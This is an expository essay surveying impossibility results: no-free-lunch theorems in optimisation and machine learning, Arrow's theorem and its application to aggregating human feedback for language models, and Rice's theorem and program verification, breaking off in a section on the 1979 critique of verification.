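Some related theorems don't average over problems. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early argument of this kind, which resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. For any program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program is always wrong about this sequence, although another program could predict it perfectly. Belot (2020) shows in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* that any method predicts every digit correctly from some point on for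 only countably many infinite sequences, and fails for uncountably many. Belot also quotes a textbook which concludes that "no such universal learner exists". That is true if a universal learner must succeed at everything, but how much it matters depends on whether anyone ever encounters the sequences on which a method fails.

### Which sets of problems the theorem covers

Nobody needs to solve all possible problems, so later researchers asked which smaller sets the search theorem covers. They sharpened the theorem by proving that all algorithms perform equally over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function in the set. In the three-point example, the functions with exactly one 1 form such a set, and two trials find the 1 in two of these three functions,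 whichever points the algorithm tries. If we remove the function with its 1 at point 3, the set is no longer closed, and a search of points 1 and 2 always succeeds.

Igel and Toussaint report that sets of functions closed under permutation are a negligible share of all sets of functions. For functions that assign one of two values to each of three points, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed under permutation. With ten points, 2,047 of about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup> are.

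This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody picks problems by drawing a set at random. In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, a review of the debate, McDermott (2019) points out that any particular set would be vanishingly unlikely on such a draw, including every set that people care about. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument. In most practical problems some points are neighbours, and neighbouring points can't have wildly different values. For example, making a wing slightly thicker changes its drag only slightly. Shuffling the values could put the best one next to the worst, so a set of functions with a limit on steepness isn't closed under permutation. They also proved that when functions are not equally likely, all algorithms perform equally if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability.

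If a set of problems doesn't meet these conditions, some algorithms beat others on it, but the theorem doesn't show which ones. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "free appetizer".

### The argument in evolutionary computation

The theorem caused the most trouble in evolutionary computation, whose algorithms imitate natural selection. A genetic algorithm keeps the best candidates in a population, then mutates and recombines them. Its supporters often presented it as needing no prior knowledge of the problem. According to Culberson, many early papers also claimed that one way of recombining candidates was simply better than another, usually based on a few test functions. Wolpert and Macready circulated their theorem as a technical report in 1995, and that July the International Conference on Genetic Algorithms held a panel on it.

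Radcliffe and Surry wrote the same year that the results showed "the futility of trying to construct universal algorithms", and they wanted researchers to study how to build knowledge about a class of problems into an algorithm. They had already compared four ways of encoding a round trip through a set of cities, and most of their algorithms worked better when the parts of the encoding affected the trip's length more independently. To compare algorithms, they proposed that researchers define a class of problems, tune the algorithms on some of its members and test them on others chosen at random, instead of refining everything on one small collection of test problems.

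This advice was good regardless of the theorem. But Radcliffe and Surry used "domain" to mean any set that leaves out some functions, whereas most readers take it to mean an area of application, such as vehicle routing or bioinformatics. McDermott blames this ambiguity for much of the confusion. An algorithm that beats random search on one set of functions must do worse than random search on the rest, but nobody may ever want to optimise the rest. The theorem is therefore consistent with a single algorithm beating random search in every area of application. McDermott also found researchers who treated experiments as evidence for the theorem. One team compared algorithms in 42 traffic-simulation experiments, found that different ones won, and wrote that this "proves the validity" of the theorems. A mathematical theorem doesn't need experimental support, and 42 problems are far too few for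 this one to apply.

Culberson thought that complexity theory, the study of NP-hardness and similar limits, was a much bigger obstacle to the field's claims. The opponent who invents random values needs an exponentially large memory to keep the answers consistent, so most of the functions in the average have no short description. NP-hardness results concern much narrower classes. Unless P = NP, for example, no efficient algorithm can colour the points of every network with the fewest colours that let linked points differ, even when it has a complete map of the network. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't restrict this case, because it counts only trials. An algorithm could work out the best colouring by brute force, however long that takes, and submit it as a single trial. Culberson left open whether a similar theorem holds when the opponent is limited to functions that a computer can evaluate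 with modest time and memory.

There is no documented effect on funding. McDermott describes quarrels over interpretation but no lost grants, and quotes a researcher who complained that the theorems "should have produced dramatic changes" in the field. Researchers kept inventing general-purpose search algorithms and often cited the theorems in their introductions, perhaps to forestall objections from reviewers. The 1995 report and the 1997 article had more than 7,000 citations between them by February 2018, and Wolpert counted over 10,000 for the article alone by the summer of 2020. Theorists have since used the name "no free lunch" for limits in other fields, including limits on attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a model's output.

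The theorems did lead to some new research. They revealed a close mathematical parallel between search and learning, which Wolpert used to carry techniques from one field to the other. One of these is cross-validation, in which researchers test a method on data they have held back. In search, cross-validation can adjust an algorithm's settings using past trials, without running new ones. This improved already good search algorithms in experiments, although Wolpert accepts that the theorems rule out any general guarantee that it will.

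### The argument against evolution

William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, used the theorems to argue against Darwin's theory in a 2002 book called *No Free Lunch*. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.2* summarises the argument and the usual replies. Dembski reasoned that evolution is a search, and that no search beats blind chance when averaged over all fitness functions, which assign each organism a degree of reproductive success. He argued that the information needed to find complex organisms must therefore have already been in the fitness function, and that it could only have come from a designer.

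One reply is that the theorem assumes a fitness function that doesn't depend on the search, whereas living populations change their environment and one another's chances of survival. *The No Free Lunch Theorems and Their Applications to Evolutionary Algorithms* (Perakh, 2003) reports that the biologist H. Allen Orr considered the use of the theorems the most serious flaw in Dembski's position. Dembski answered in a 2005 blog post, quoted on atwiki's *NFL定理をめぐるDembski*, that the book had a whole section on co-evolution. He had already written that the theorems were not important to the main argument, which was about where the information comes from.

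A simpler reply is that evolution doesn't face an average over all fitness functions. Organisms that differ by one mutation usually have similar chances of survival, so fitness isn't assigned at random. Culberson had asked years earlier how life could have got so far given the theorem, and answered that the universe follows strong natural laws and does not look random. Dembski could still ask why the laws are like that, but the theorem is irrelevant to that question.

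Shallit (2002) called the book "pseudomathematics" in a review. Wolpert, in a review excerpted on FRDB Archives, called its arguments "fatally informal and imprecise" and described the book as "written in jello".

### Is a general-purpose learner possible?

In machine learning, people took the theorems to mean that an expert must inspect each problem and choose a suitable learner by hand. The main reply relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can print a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most one string in 1,024 has a program shorter than the string by 11 bits or more. So an average over all possible data is almost entirely an average over data without any pattern.

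Lattimore and Hutter gave simpler functions more weight and proved that some algorithm then does better than chance, though they call this first result "extremely weak". They had more success with an algorithm that chooses the simplest function consistent with the training data. It does well on simple functions if the training examples are a random sample, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose the examples are the sixteen four-digit binary strings in order, and the correct label is the first digit. An algorithm that trains on the first eight receives only the label 0, so it will probably predict 0 for the other eight and get them all wrong. No computer can run Lattimore and Hutter's algorithm exactly, because it measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

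Goldblum and colleagues therefore looked for a preference for simplicity in real data and real networks. They used a standard program to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but the same data compressed only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled it at random. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained an image-recognition network on these images. The network performed well even though its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which isn't true of such data. A mathematical guarantee based on how far they could compress the trained network accounted for most of its accuracy.

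Language models also favour simple sequences. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the complexity of the sequence's shortest formula. Goldblum and colleagues also had GPT-2 models generate strings of 100 binary digits, and measured each string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Random strings averaged 98.4, strings from untrained models 98.0, and strings from trained models between 46 and 61. With 100,000 strings from each source, the preference in untrained models is statistically certain but tiny, so nearly all of the effect came from training.

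Another experiment tested whether one learner can suit both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a small network, does well on the small image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while ViT, a large transformer, does better on the much bigger ImageNet. The experiment combined the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the large one. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

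| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination nearly matches the better network on two of the three tasks and falls three points short on CIFAR-100. All three tasks involve labelled pictures, so the results are modest evidence that a learner could work in any field.

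Goldblum and colleagues also calculated the risk of automating the choice of model. If someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, there is a more than 99% probability that its score will be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on new data from the same source. This doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because it guarantees only that the score is reliable, not that any of the models is good. If the labels were coin tosses, the best of the 100 million would score close to 50%, and the guarantee would still hold.

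They describe several of these experiments as proofs of concept, and concede that no mathematical proof can establish what real-world data are like. The history of the field is stronger evidence. Specialised programs for vision and language gave way to neural networks, and then largely to one design, the transformer. A single model can now write software, interpret images and prove mathematical theorems. These tasks did not each need their own learning algorithm, contrary to what some might have inferred from the theorems. The models are still not universal in the theorems' sense, since no amount of training will let them predict coin tosses.

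### Wolpert's own interpretation

Wolpert writes that "in no sense" do the theorems recommend treating all problems as equally likely. That assumption is a tool for studying other cases. The central result is a formula for the probability that algorithm A achieves a score φ after m trials:

P(φ | A, m) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(f) D(f, φ, A, m).

Here P(f) is the probability of meeting the function f, and D is the probability that A scores φ on f. The first factor describes the world and the second describes the algorithm, so performance depends on how well the two match. Decades of work on finding the shortest round trip, for example, have presumably produced algorithms that match the trips people want to plan.

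Wolpert proves that if we average over all possible distributions P(f), every algorithm again performs equally, so pointing out that real problems are not equally likely doesn't justify any particular algorithm. Wolpert and Macready had therefore insisted that a practitioner must know the structure of the problem and build it into the algorithm. McDermott replies that nobody needs to be able to describe the structure. Researchers keep the algorithms that work and drop the others, so a supposedly generic algorithm may already fit the problems people have. Neural networks seem to support this, since engineers found that they worked on many kinds of data long before anyone could say much about why.

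Wolpert makes a similar point about Kolmogorov complexity. He notes that Lattimore and Hutter assume simple functions are more likely and then show that some algorithms are better than others, which is consistent with the theorems. He is right, but Lattimore and Hutter are unlikely to disagree, because they reject only the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Goldblum and colleagues go further and argue that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of what to build into a model. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about whether the theorems are useful, not about what they prove.

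Wolpert's favourite illustration is "anti-cross-validation". A scientist who uses cross-validation picks the algorithm that does best on held-out data, while a second scientist picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible targets, the second scientist's predictions are just as good. No one would work this way, so everyone who tests theories on new observations is assuming something about the world, and according to Wolpert nobody has stated that assumption formally. A justification may come from head-to-head comparisons like the one between the three search orders. Even when two methods have equal averages, one can sometimes beat the other by a wide margin and never lose by as much. It is still unknown whether cross-validation has this advantage over anti-cross-validation.

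## Arrow's theorem and the study of collective choice

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five seemingly modest conditions at once. Economists and mathematicians used the theorem productively by asking what becomes possible when one condition is dropped. Some political scientists instead concluded that elections cannot reveal what the public wants, which is more than the theorem proves. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, how much the result restricts a method depends largely on whether the method has to handle every possible case.

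### The five conditions

The difficulty goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Suppose three voters rank three options.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. The winner also depends on the order of voting. If the voters choose between A and B and then put the winner against C, C wins, but if they start with B and C, A wins.

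Condorcet and his successors mostly studied particular voting methods. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good method should meet and asked which methods meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes this approach as new. Here, a method takes one ranking from each person, with ties allowed, and returns a social preference between every two options. The table gives each condition in its modern form, with an example of a method that breaks only that condition. The examples assume an odd number of voters, at least three.

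| Condition | What it requires | A method that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority voting, limited to cases where it never produces a cycle |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting between each pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y | A fixed ranking that ignores the voters |
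| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's strict preferences always prevail | Copying voter 1's ranking |

The Borda count gives each option points for its place on each ballot. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none.

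Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. The inputs are only rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. Arrow deliberately left out strength of feeling because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's.

### Why the conditions conflict

The proof shows that any method meeting the first four conditions has a dictator. A group of voters is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the other voters prefer. The weak Pareto condition makes the group of all voters decisive.

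A group that can overrule everyone else on one pair of options can do so on every pair. Suppose a group gets A ranked above B even when everyone else prefers B to A. Let the group's members all rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. Society ranks A above B because the group does, and B above C because everyone does, so it must rank A above C. We haven't specified how the people outside the group rank A against C, and by independence, the social ranking of A and C depends only on how individuals rank those two options. The group therefore gets A above C whatever the others think. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the group is decisive.

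Any decisive group of two or more people also contains a smaller decisive group. To find it, we split the group into two parts and give the first part voter 1's ranking from the table above, the second part voter 2's, and everyone outside the group voter 3's. Both parts prefer B to C, so society ranks B above C. If society also ranks A above C, the first part has prevailed against everyone else, since they all prefer C to A. If not, society ranks C at least as high as A, and therefore ranks B above A. The second part has then prevailed, since everyone else prefers A to B. One of the two parts is therefore decisive. We can keep splitting until the decisive group has one member, who is the dictator.

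Each split relies on Condorcet's cycle. The proof needs enough variety in the rankings for such a cycle to be possible, but it doesn't need every combination. Much of the later debate was about whether real voters ever produce one.

### Riker's pessimistic reading

William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, drew the most pessimistic conclusions from Arrow's theorem. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he led political scientists to discover Arrow's work. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker attacked what he called populism, the view that elections show what the people want and that governments should carry it out.

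*Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) separates two arguments in the book. One is that different voting methods can produce different winners from the same preferences, and Arrow's theorem shows that none of them meets every reasonable standard. Since we have no independent way to find the correct result, on this argument we cannot claim that any method reports the will of the people. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) quotes Riker's conclusion that sometimes "the social choice is as much an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as of what people want.

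Riker's other argument is that voting can be manipulated even when everyone agrees on a method. A chairperson can choose the order of votes, and voters can misreport their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had proved in the 1970s that if a method picks a single winner from people's rankings and at least three options can win, then either one voter always gets their favourite, or someone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Since observers can't tell which results involved manipulation, Riker held that all of them are meaningless. In a passage quoted on Econlib, he wrote that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty."

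Riker still defended elections, but only as a way to remove bad officials. A politician who expects to lose votes for corruption or incompetence has a reason to avoid both, even if the election result doesn't express anyone's will.

Gerry Mackie, the best-known critic of this reading, writes that it "approached the status of orthodoxy" in political science, although not all social choice theorists accepted it. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), he recalls a conversation with a China specialist who thought Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be arbitrary, and concluded that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. That conclusion doesn't follow even from Riker's own premises, because a dictatorship also violates one of Arrow's conditions and gives people no way to remove a bad ruler.

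### Mackie's reply

Mackie argues that cycles are rare, that the independence condition is not compelling, and that Riker's historical examples of manipulation are mostly wrong. The argument about independence is the hardest to settle. Dowding adapts one of Mackie's examples, in which five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians choose one drink for a reception. The business school group ranks beer first and coffee second, while the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Beer wins a majority vote by five to four. With six drinks on the list, coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25, because this method takes account of how low the theologians rank beer. Mackie thinks this is the better result, even though the Borda count violates the independence condition.

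Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians put them at the bottom. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 points to 56, although the theologians are as unwilling to drink it as before. If the theologians pretend to like beer least of all, its score falls to 45 and coffee wins again. Nobody has changed their ranking of coffee against beer, so the independence condition forbids the result from changing. The Borda count therefore measures how many options lie between two drinks, which is only a rough guide to how much anyone cares. People can also gain by controlling the list or misreporting their views.

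Mackie is more persuasive about manipulation. In one of his best-known cases, Riker argued that politicians had brought about the US Civil War by using slavery to break up an existing majority. Mackie's publisher, Cambridge University Press, says the book examines every serious example of this kind and finds almost all of the factual claims mistaken. Dowding considers this the best part of the book, but points out that it leaves out a case from the 1970s, when Charles Plott and Michael Levine successfully steered a flying club's choice of aircraft by designing the agenda. Mackie set the case aside as distasteful, which is a poor reason for ignoring evidence. The case does suggest, however, that manipulation works best when the manipulator knows much more than the voters.

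The inference from "some results involve manipulation" to "all results are meaningless" is weaker still. The economist Bryan Caplan called it the "Mathematician's Fallacy" on Econlib in 2005, because it treats anything short of proof as worthless. We can be fairly confident that a public pension is popular without proving that nobody manipulated the vote that created it. *Public Choice Defended*, a law review reply to Mackie, takes a more modest position than Riker's and describes the failure of voting methods as an "occasional problem".

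Part of Riker's case survives even if cycles never occur. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, considers the principle that an election is legitimate only if the people think no other available outcome is better. If "the people think" means that a majority thinks so, then no outcome is legitimate when preferences form a cycle, even if every voter is honest and well informed and the election is fair. That is hard to accept, and it counts against the principle however unlikely cycles are, because a principle of legitimacy is supposed to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones.

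Ingham argues more broadly that we can't judge the theorem's assumptions without saying what we are applying it to. A definition of legitimacy may have to cover every possible electorate, but a town choosing a voting method only needs a method that works for the preferences its voters are likely to have. Riker's conclusion is about all actual elections, so he needs evidence about actual voters to support it.

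Mackie also asks why people took a theorem about voting as an argument against democracy, but took a theorem about markets as an argument in favour of markets. Arrow helped to prove that competitive markets are efficient under certain conditions, such as buyers and sellers being well informed and too small to affect prices. Economists could have presented this as a proof that real markets, which don't meet the conditions, aren't guaranteed to be efficient.

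### How often majorities cycle

Riker thought cycles were almost universal but usually hidden. Kurrild-Klitgaard explains that early calculations supported this view by assuming that every ranking is equally likely. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings produce a cycle, or about 6%. The probability approaches 100% as the number of options grows. But treating every ranking as equally likely is the same kind of assumption that makes learning impossible in the no-free-lunch theorems. Cycles can become rare if groups of voters have similar views or are indifferent between some options.

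The largest study of the evidence, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), found almost no majority cycles. It used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, in which more than 424,000 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, then compared every pair of options within each election. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle that left no overall winner, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Across all the elections, five of the 8,099 possible sets of three options formed cycles.

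Close results don't make a cycle likely. In the Dutch sample for 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. A cycle would have appeared if both results had gone the other way. A new sample would most easily reverse both by including more people who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 third, but only about 5% of respondents had this ranking. Voters mostly preferred parties close to them on the left-right scale, so few ranked the centrist party last.

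These figures come from surveys that asked about at most nine parties or candidates, so they don't cover decisions with far more options, such as a legislature's choice of a budget. When three selfish people divide a sum of money by majority vote, any division can lose to another, because two of them can always agree to take the third's share. Researchers have also found probable cycles elsewhere. Kurrild-Klitgaard cites an analysis of polls before Romania's 2009 presidential election, which found it very likely that majorities preferred Antonescu to Băsescu, Băsescu to Geoană and Geoană to Antonescu. Barbaro and Kurella mention two more probable cases, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

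Riker's claim that the choice of voting method matters has more support. The Condorcet winner, the option that would beat every other in a two-way vote, became the largest party in only 61% of the parliamentary elections under proportional representation. Vicente Fox won Mexico's 2000 presidential election, although the survey suggested he would have lost a two-way vote against each of his main rivals. But these results come from ballots that collect very little information. When Barbaro and Kurella applied the Borda count to the full rankings, it picked the Condorcet winner about 93% of the time.

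### Ways out

Duncan Black's 1948 result avoids the impossibility by giving up the unrestricted domain. It assumes that preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options lie along a line, such as room temperatures, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. If three people want 18, 20 and 23 degrees, 20 wins. Choosing the median also removes the incentive to lie. If the person who wants 23 asked for 30, the median would still be 20.

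The guarantee no longer holds when preferences don't fit on one line. A choice about both the level of a tax and how to spend the revenue may have no majority winner. Large electorates always contain some people whose preferences aren't single-peaked, but Barbaro and Kurella's results suggest that an approximate fit is usually enough to prevent cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites evidence that discussion before a vote sometimes brings preferences closer to a single line.

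In 1970 Amartya Sen allowed methods to use information about how well off each option would make each person, and proved that the impossibility remains unless we can compare one person's gains with another's. Suppose that, for the voters in the table of rankings, A, B and C are worth 10, 1 and 0 to voter 1, 0, 3 and 2 to voter 2, and 2, 0 and 3 to voter 3. The totals are 12, 4 and 5, so A wins. Without such comparisons, we could equally well multiply voter 2's numbers by ten. The totals would then be 12, 31 and 23, and B would win, although nobody's preferences had changed.

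Such comparisons make several methods possible. A utilitarian would add up everyone's welfare, while a follower of John Rawls might give priority to whoever is worst off. But someone has to make the comparisons and choose between these principles, and people disagree about both. Still, for decisions such as how to tax rich and poor people, making these judgments seems a better use of effort than looking for an answer in rankings alone.

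Voters can also grade the options instead of ranking them. Suppose each person rates every option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and society ranks the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. Arrow acknowledged the possibility in a 2012 interview, saying that it "changes the nature of voting."

Grades help only if people mean roughly the same thing by them. If one person's "good" might be another's "poor", the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. Choosing the winner by median grade can also go against a majority. Suppose three voters grade A as excellent, acceptable and poor, and B as good, poor and good, respectively. Two of them prefer A, but B wins because its median grade is good and A's is only acceptable. Grading doesn't prevent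 strategic voting in general either, because Gibbard's version of the theorem about manipulation covers any kind of ballot.

Giving up the social ordering condition is less attractive. We could require consistency only for strict preferences. Society could then be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but still prefer A to C. Gibbard proved that this weaker requirement replaces the dictator with a group whose members can each veto any strict social preference.

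### From RAND to mechanism design

Arrow started on the problem in 1948 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute under contract to the US Air Force. RAND's researchers were using game theory to study conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union, and treated each country as a player with its own preferences. The philosopher Olaf Helmer asked Arrow what justified this, since a country consists of many people who disagree. Arrow expected to write a short explanation, but his attempt led to the theorem.

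Public money also helped the subject spread. A National Science Foundation grant paid for a 1963 meeting that led to the Public Choice Society, a group of economists and political scientists who studied politics with economic methods. Riker became one of its first presidents, and at Rochester he trained many of the people who took formal theory into other political science departments. There they studied how institutions such as committees and voting rules keep majorities stable. So even the pessimistic reading produced a research programme. But we can't credit all of its success to Arrow, because it also owed a lot to game theory and to Riker's skill at building a department.

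The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem had a similar effect. Since no general method can guarantee honest voting, researchers could ask which special cases allow it. This became a central question in mechanism design, a field Leonid Hurwicz had begun around 1960. It studies how to design rules that produce good results even when people act in their own interests and keep information private. In a sealed-bid auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 should bid exactly that. A lower bid can't reduce the price if they win, but it might lose them the painting, and a higher bid adds only wins in which they pay more than $100. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because each bidder cares only about whether they get the painting and what they pay. Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007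 Nobel prize in economics for mechanism design.

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that under some voting methods, working out how to vote strategically is NP-hard, even though counting the votes is easy. They hoped this negative theorem might protect elections from the manipulation that an earlier one had shown to be possible. But NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, and later researchers found that manipulators can often work out how to vote in more typical elections.

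Arrow's theorem ended the search for a method that uses only rankings and meets all five conditions for every electorate. That search was a small part of the study of voting, and researchers have continued to compare imperfect methods. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods* describes a 2024–25 study of about 4,000 real elections with ranked ballots. The study found that instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences, nearly always chose the same winner as methods based on two-way contests. Both did well at resisting strategic voting and at preventing losing candidates from changing the result.

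The larger gain was Arrow's method, which is to state requirements exactly, prove which ones conflict, and then decide what to give up. Others have since applied it to choosing between scientific theories and to conflicting requirements on explanations of neural networks.

### Aligning AI with many people's preferences

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people disagree, the scores have to combine their preferences somehow.

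Abhilash Mishra argued in 2023 that, because of Arrow's theorem and related results, no voting rule can use human feedback to align a model with everybody's values. Mishra recommended that developers disclose how they combine preferences and build models for narrower groups of users. The impossibility result applies to a single method that must satisfy all the conditions for every group of people. It doesn't show that every way of combining feedback is equally bad, or that a model must give everyone the same answer.

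In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers already face questions that social choice theorists have studied for decades, such as whose feedback to collect, whether to ask for rankings or ratings, and how to combine them. Luise Ge and colleagues showed that year how social choice theory can help. They proved that when an answer's score is a linear function of its features, standard training methods can score one answer above another even if everyone prefers the second. They also designed a method that avoids this.

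Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already shown in 2023 that the usual training method implicitly ranks answers by something like the Borda count. The method therefore has the weakness Dowding found with the drinks. A developer can reverse the ranking of two answers by changing which other answers people see, even if nobody changes their mind about which of the two is better.

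## Undecidability and the checking of computer programs

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that, for any nontrivial question about what programs do, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Like Arrow's theorem, this result rules out only a method that works in every possible case, and people who check software usually need much less. Engineers have since proved important facts about flight-control software, an operating-system kernel and a compiler. The best-known attack on program verification, published in 1979, hardly used undecidability and was right about several practical difficulties. Some recent arguments that nobody can contain or verify an advanced AI system rely on undecidability, but their conclusions go beyond what Rice proved.

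### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns questions about what a program does, such as whether it always returns the square of its input. Rice proved that every yes-or-no question of this kind is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written. We can find out whether a program contains an "if" statement, for example, by reading the text.

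The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program squares its input, and we want to know whether some program A stops on an input i. We write a program T that takes a number n, runs A on i, ignores the result and then returns n². If A stops on i, T squares its input. If A runs forever, T never returns anything, so it doesn't square its input. Checking T would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The checker only has to read T, so it doesn't matter that T may run forever.

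The argument works for other properties too. If a program that never returns anything lacks the property, we replace the squaring step with any program that has it. Otherwise, we use a program that lacks the property and reverse the verdicts.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is always right, always finishes and covers every program. Checking becomes possible if we give up any one of these requirements. A bug-finding tool can give some wrong answers, and a search for a proof can run forever when no proof exists. A checker can also accept only programs in a restricted language, require the programmer to supply a proof with the program, or sometimes answer "don't know".

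### Checkers that can answer "don't know"

Suppose a program reads a whole number x between 0 and 10, calculates y from it and divides 100 by y. It crashes if y is 0. Interval analysis computes a range for each quantity without running the program, and outputs "safe" only if the range for y excludes 0.

| Formula for y | Range from the analysis | True range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 1 | 1 to 21 | 1 to 21 | Safe |
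| 3x − 2x + 1 | −19 to 31 | 1 to 11 | Don't know |
| x − 5 | −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 | Don't know |

In the second row, 3x lies between 0 and 30 and 2x between 0 and 20. The analysis doesn't record that both come from the same x, so it allows for a difference as low as −20. The resulting warning is a false alarm, whereas the third program does crash when x is 5. An answer of "safe" is always right, but "don't know" may mean either a bug or an imprecise analysis.

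Loops need an extra step so that the analysis finishes. If a counter starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 while the counter is below 100, the range of possible values grows from 0–0 to 0–1, then 0–2 and so on. When the range keeps growing, the analysis widens it to "0 or more", then uses the loop's condition to narrow it to 0–100. Patrick and Radhia Cousot generalised such methods in 1977 as abstract interpretation, which replaces a program's exact values with a simpler description that is guaranteed to include them.

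The Cousots' group later built Astrée, an analyser for flight-control software. In 2003 it proved that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, with 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors such as division by zero. This took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Astrée gave no false alarms on this program because its designers had adapted it to one family of programs, which didn't use recursion or request extra memory while running.

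Model checking explores every state that a system can reach, so in its basic form it needs a finite number of states. Hardware companies use it to check circuits. Microsoft's SLAM project extended it to device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware. One rule SLAM checks is that a driver must not acquire a lock it already holds. SLAM first reduces the driver to a model that records only whether it holds the lock. If some path through the model breaks the rule, SLAM checks whether the real driver could follow that path. If it couldn't, SLAM adds the fact needed to rule out that path to the model and tries again. This process may never end, so SLAM sometimes stops without an answer, but it worked well enough for Microsoft to release it to driver developers.

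Another Microsoft tool, Terminator, addressed the halting problem by trying to prove that a program's loops stop. For each loop, it looked for a whole number that fell on every pass and couldn't drop below zero. In a loop that subtracts 1 from x while x is positive, x is such a number. Terminator could handle pieces of Windows driver code more than 20,000 lines long. It failed on some programs, as Turing's theorem guarantees, but driver authors rarely write the kind of program that Turing used in his proof.

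The US military encountered undecidability in the 1970s, when it wanted shared computers that could hold top-secret files without leaking them to uncleared users. Strict rules on reading and writing were not enough. A hostile program with access to the secrets could signal one bit at a time by reading an unclassified file or leaving it alone, because the system stopped other users from changing a file while someone was reading it. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe a 1976 analysis which found that certifying the security of an arbitrary system is equivalent to the halting problem. Designers carried on and settled for slowing such leaks to an acceptable rate, mainly because closing every leak would have made the computers too slow for legitimate users.

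### The 1979 case against program verification

In the 1970s many computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct, the way mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that this was "bound to fail". They said that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. A proof alone settles little because it can contain a mistake that nobody notices, as Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem did for eleven years. Verifications of programs, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody would read them, so no community could correct them.

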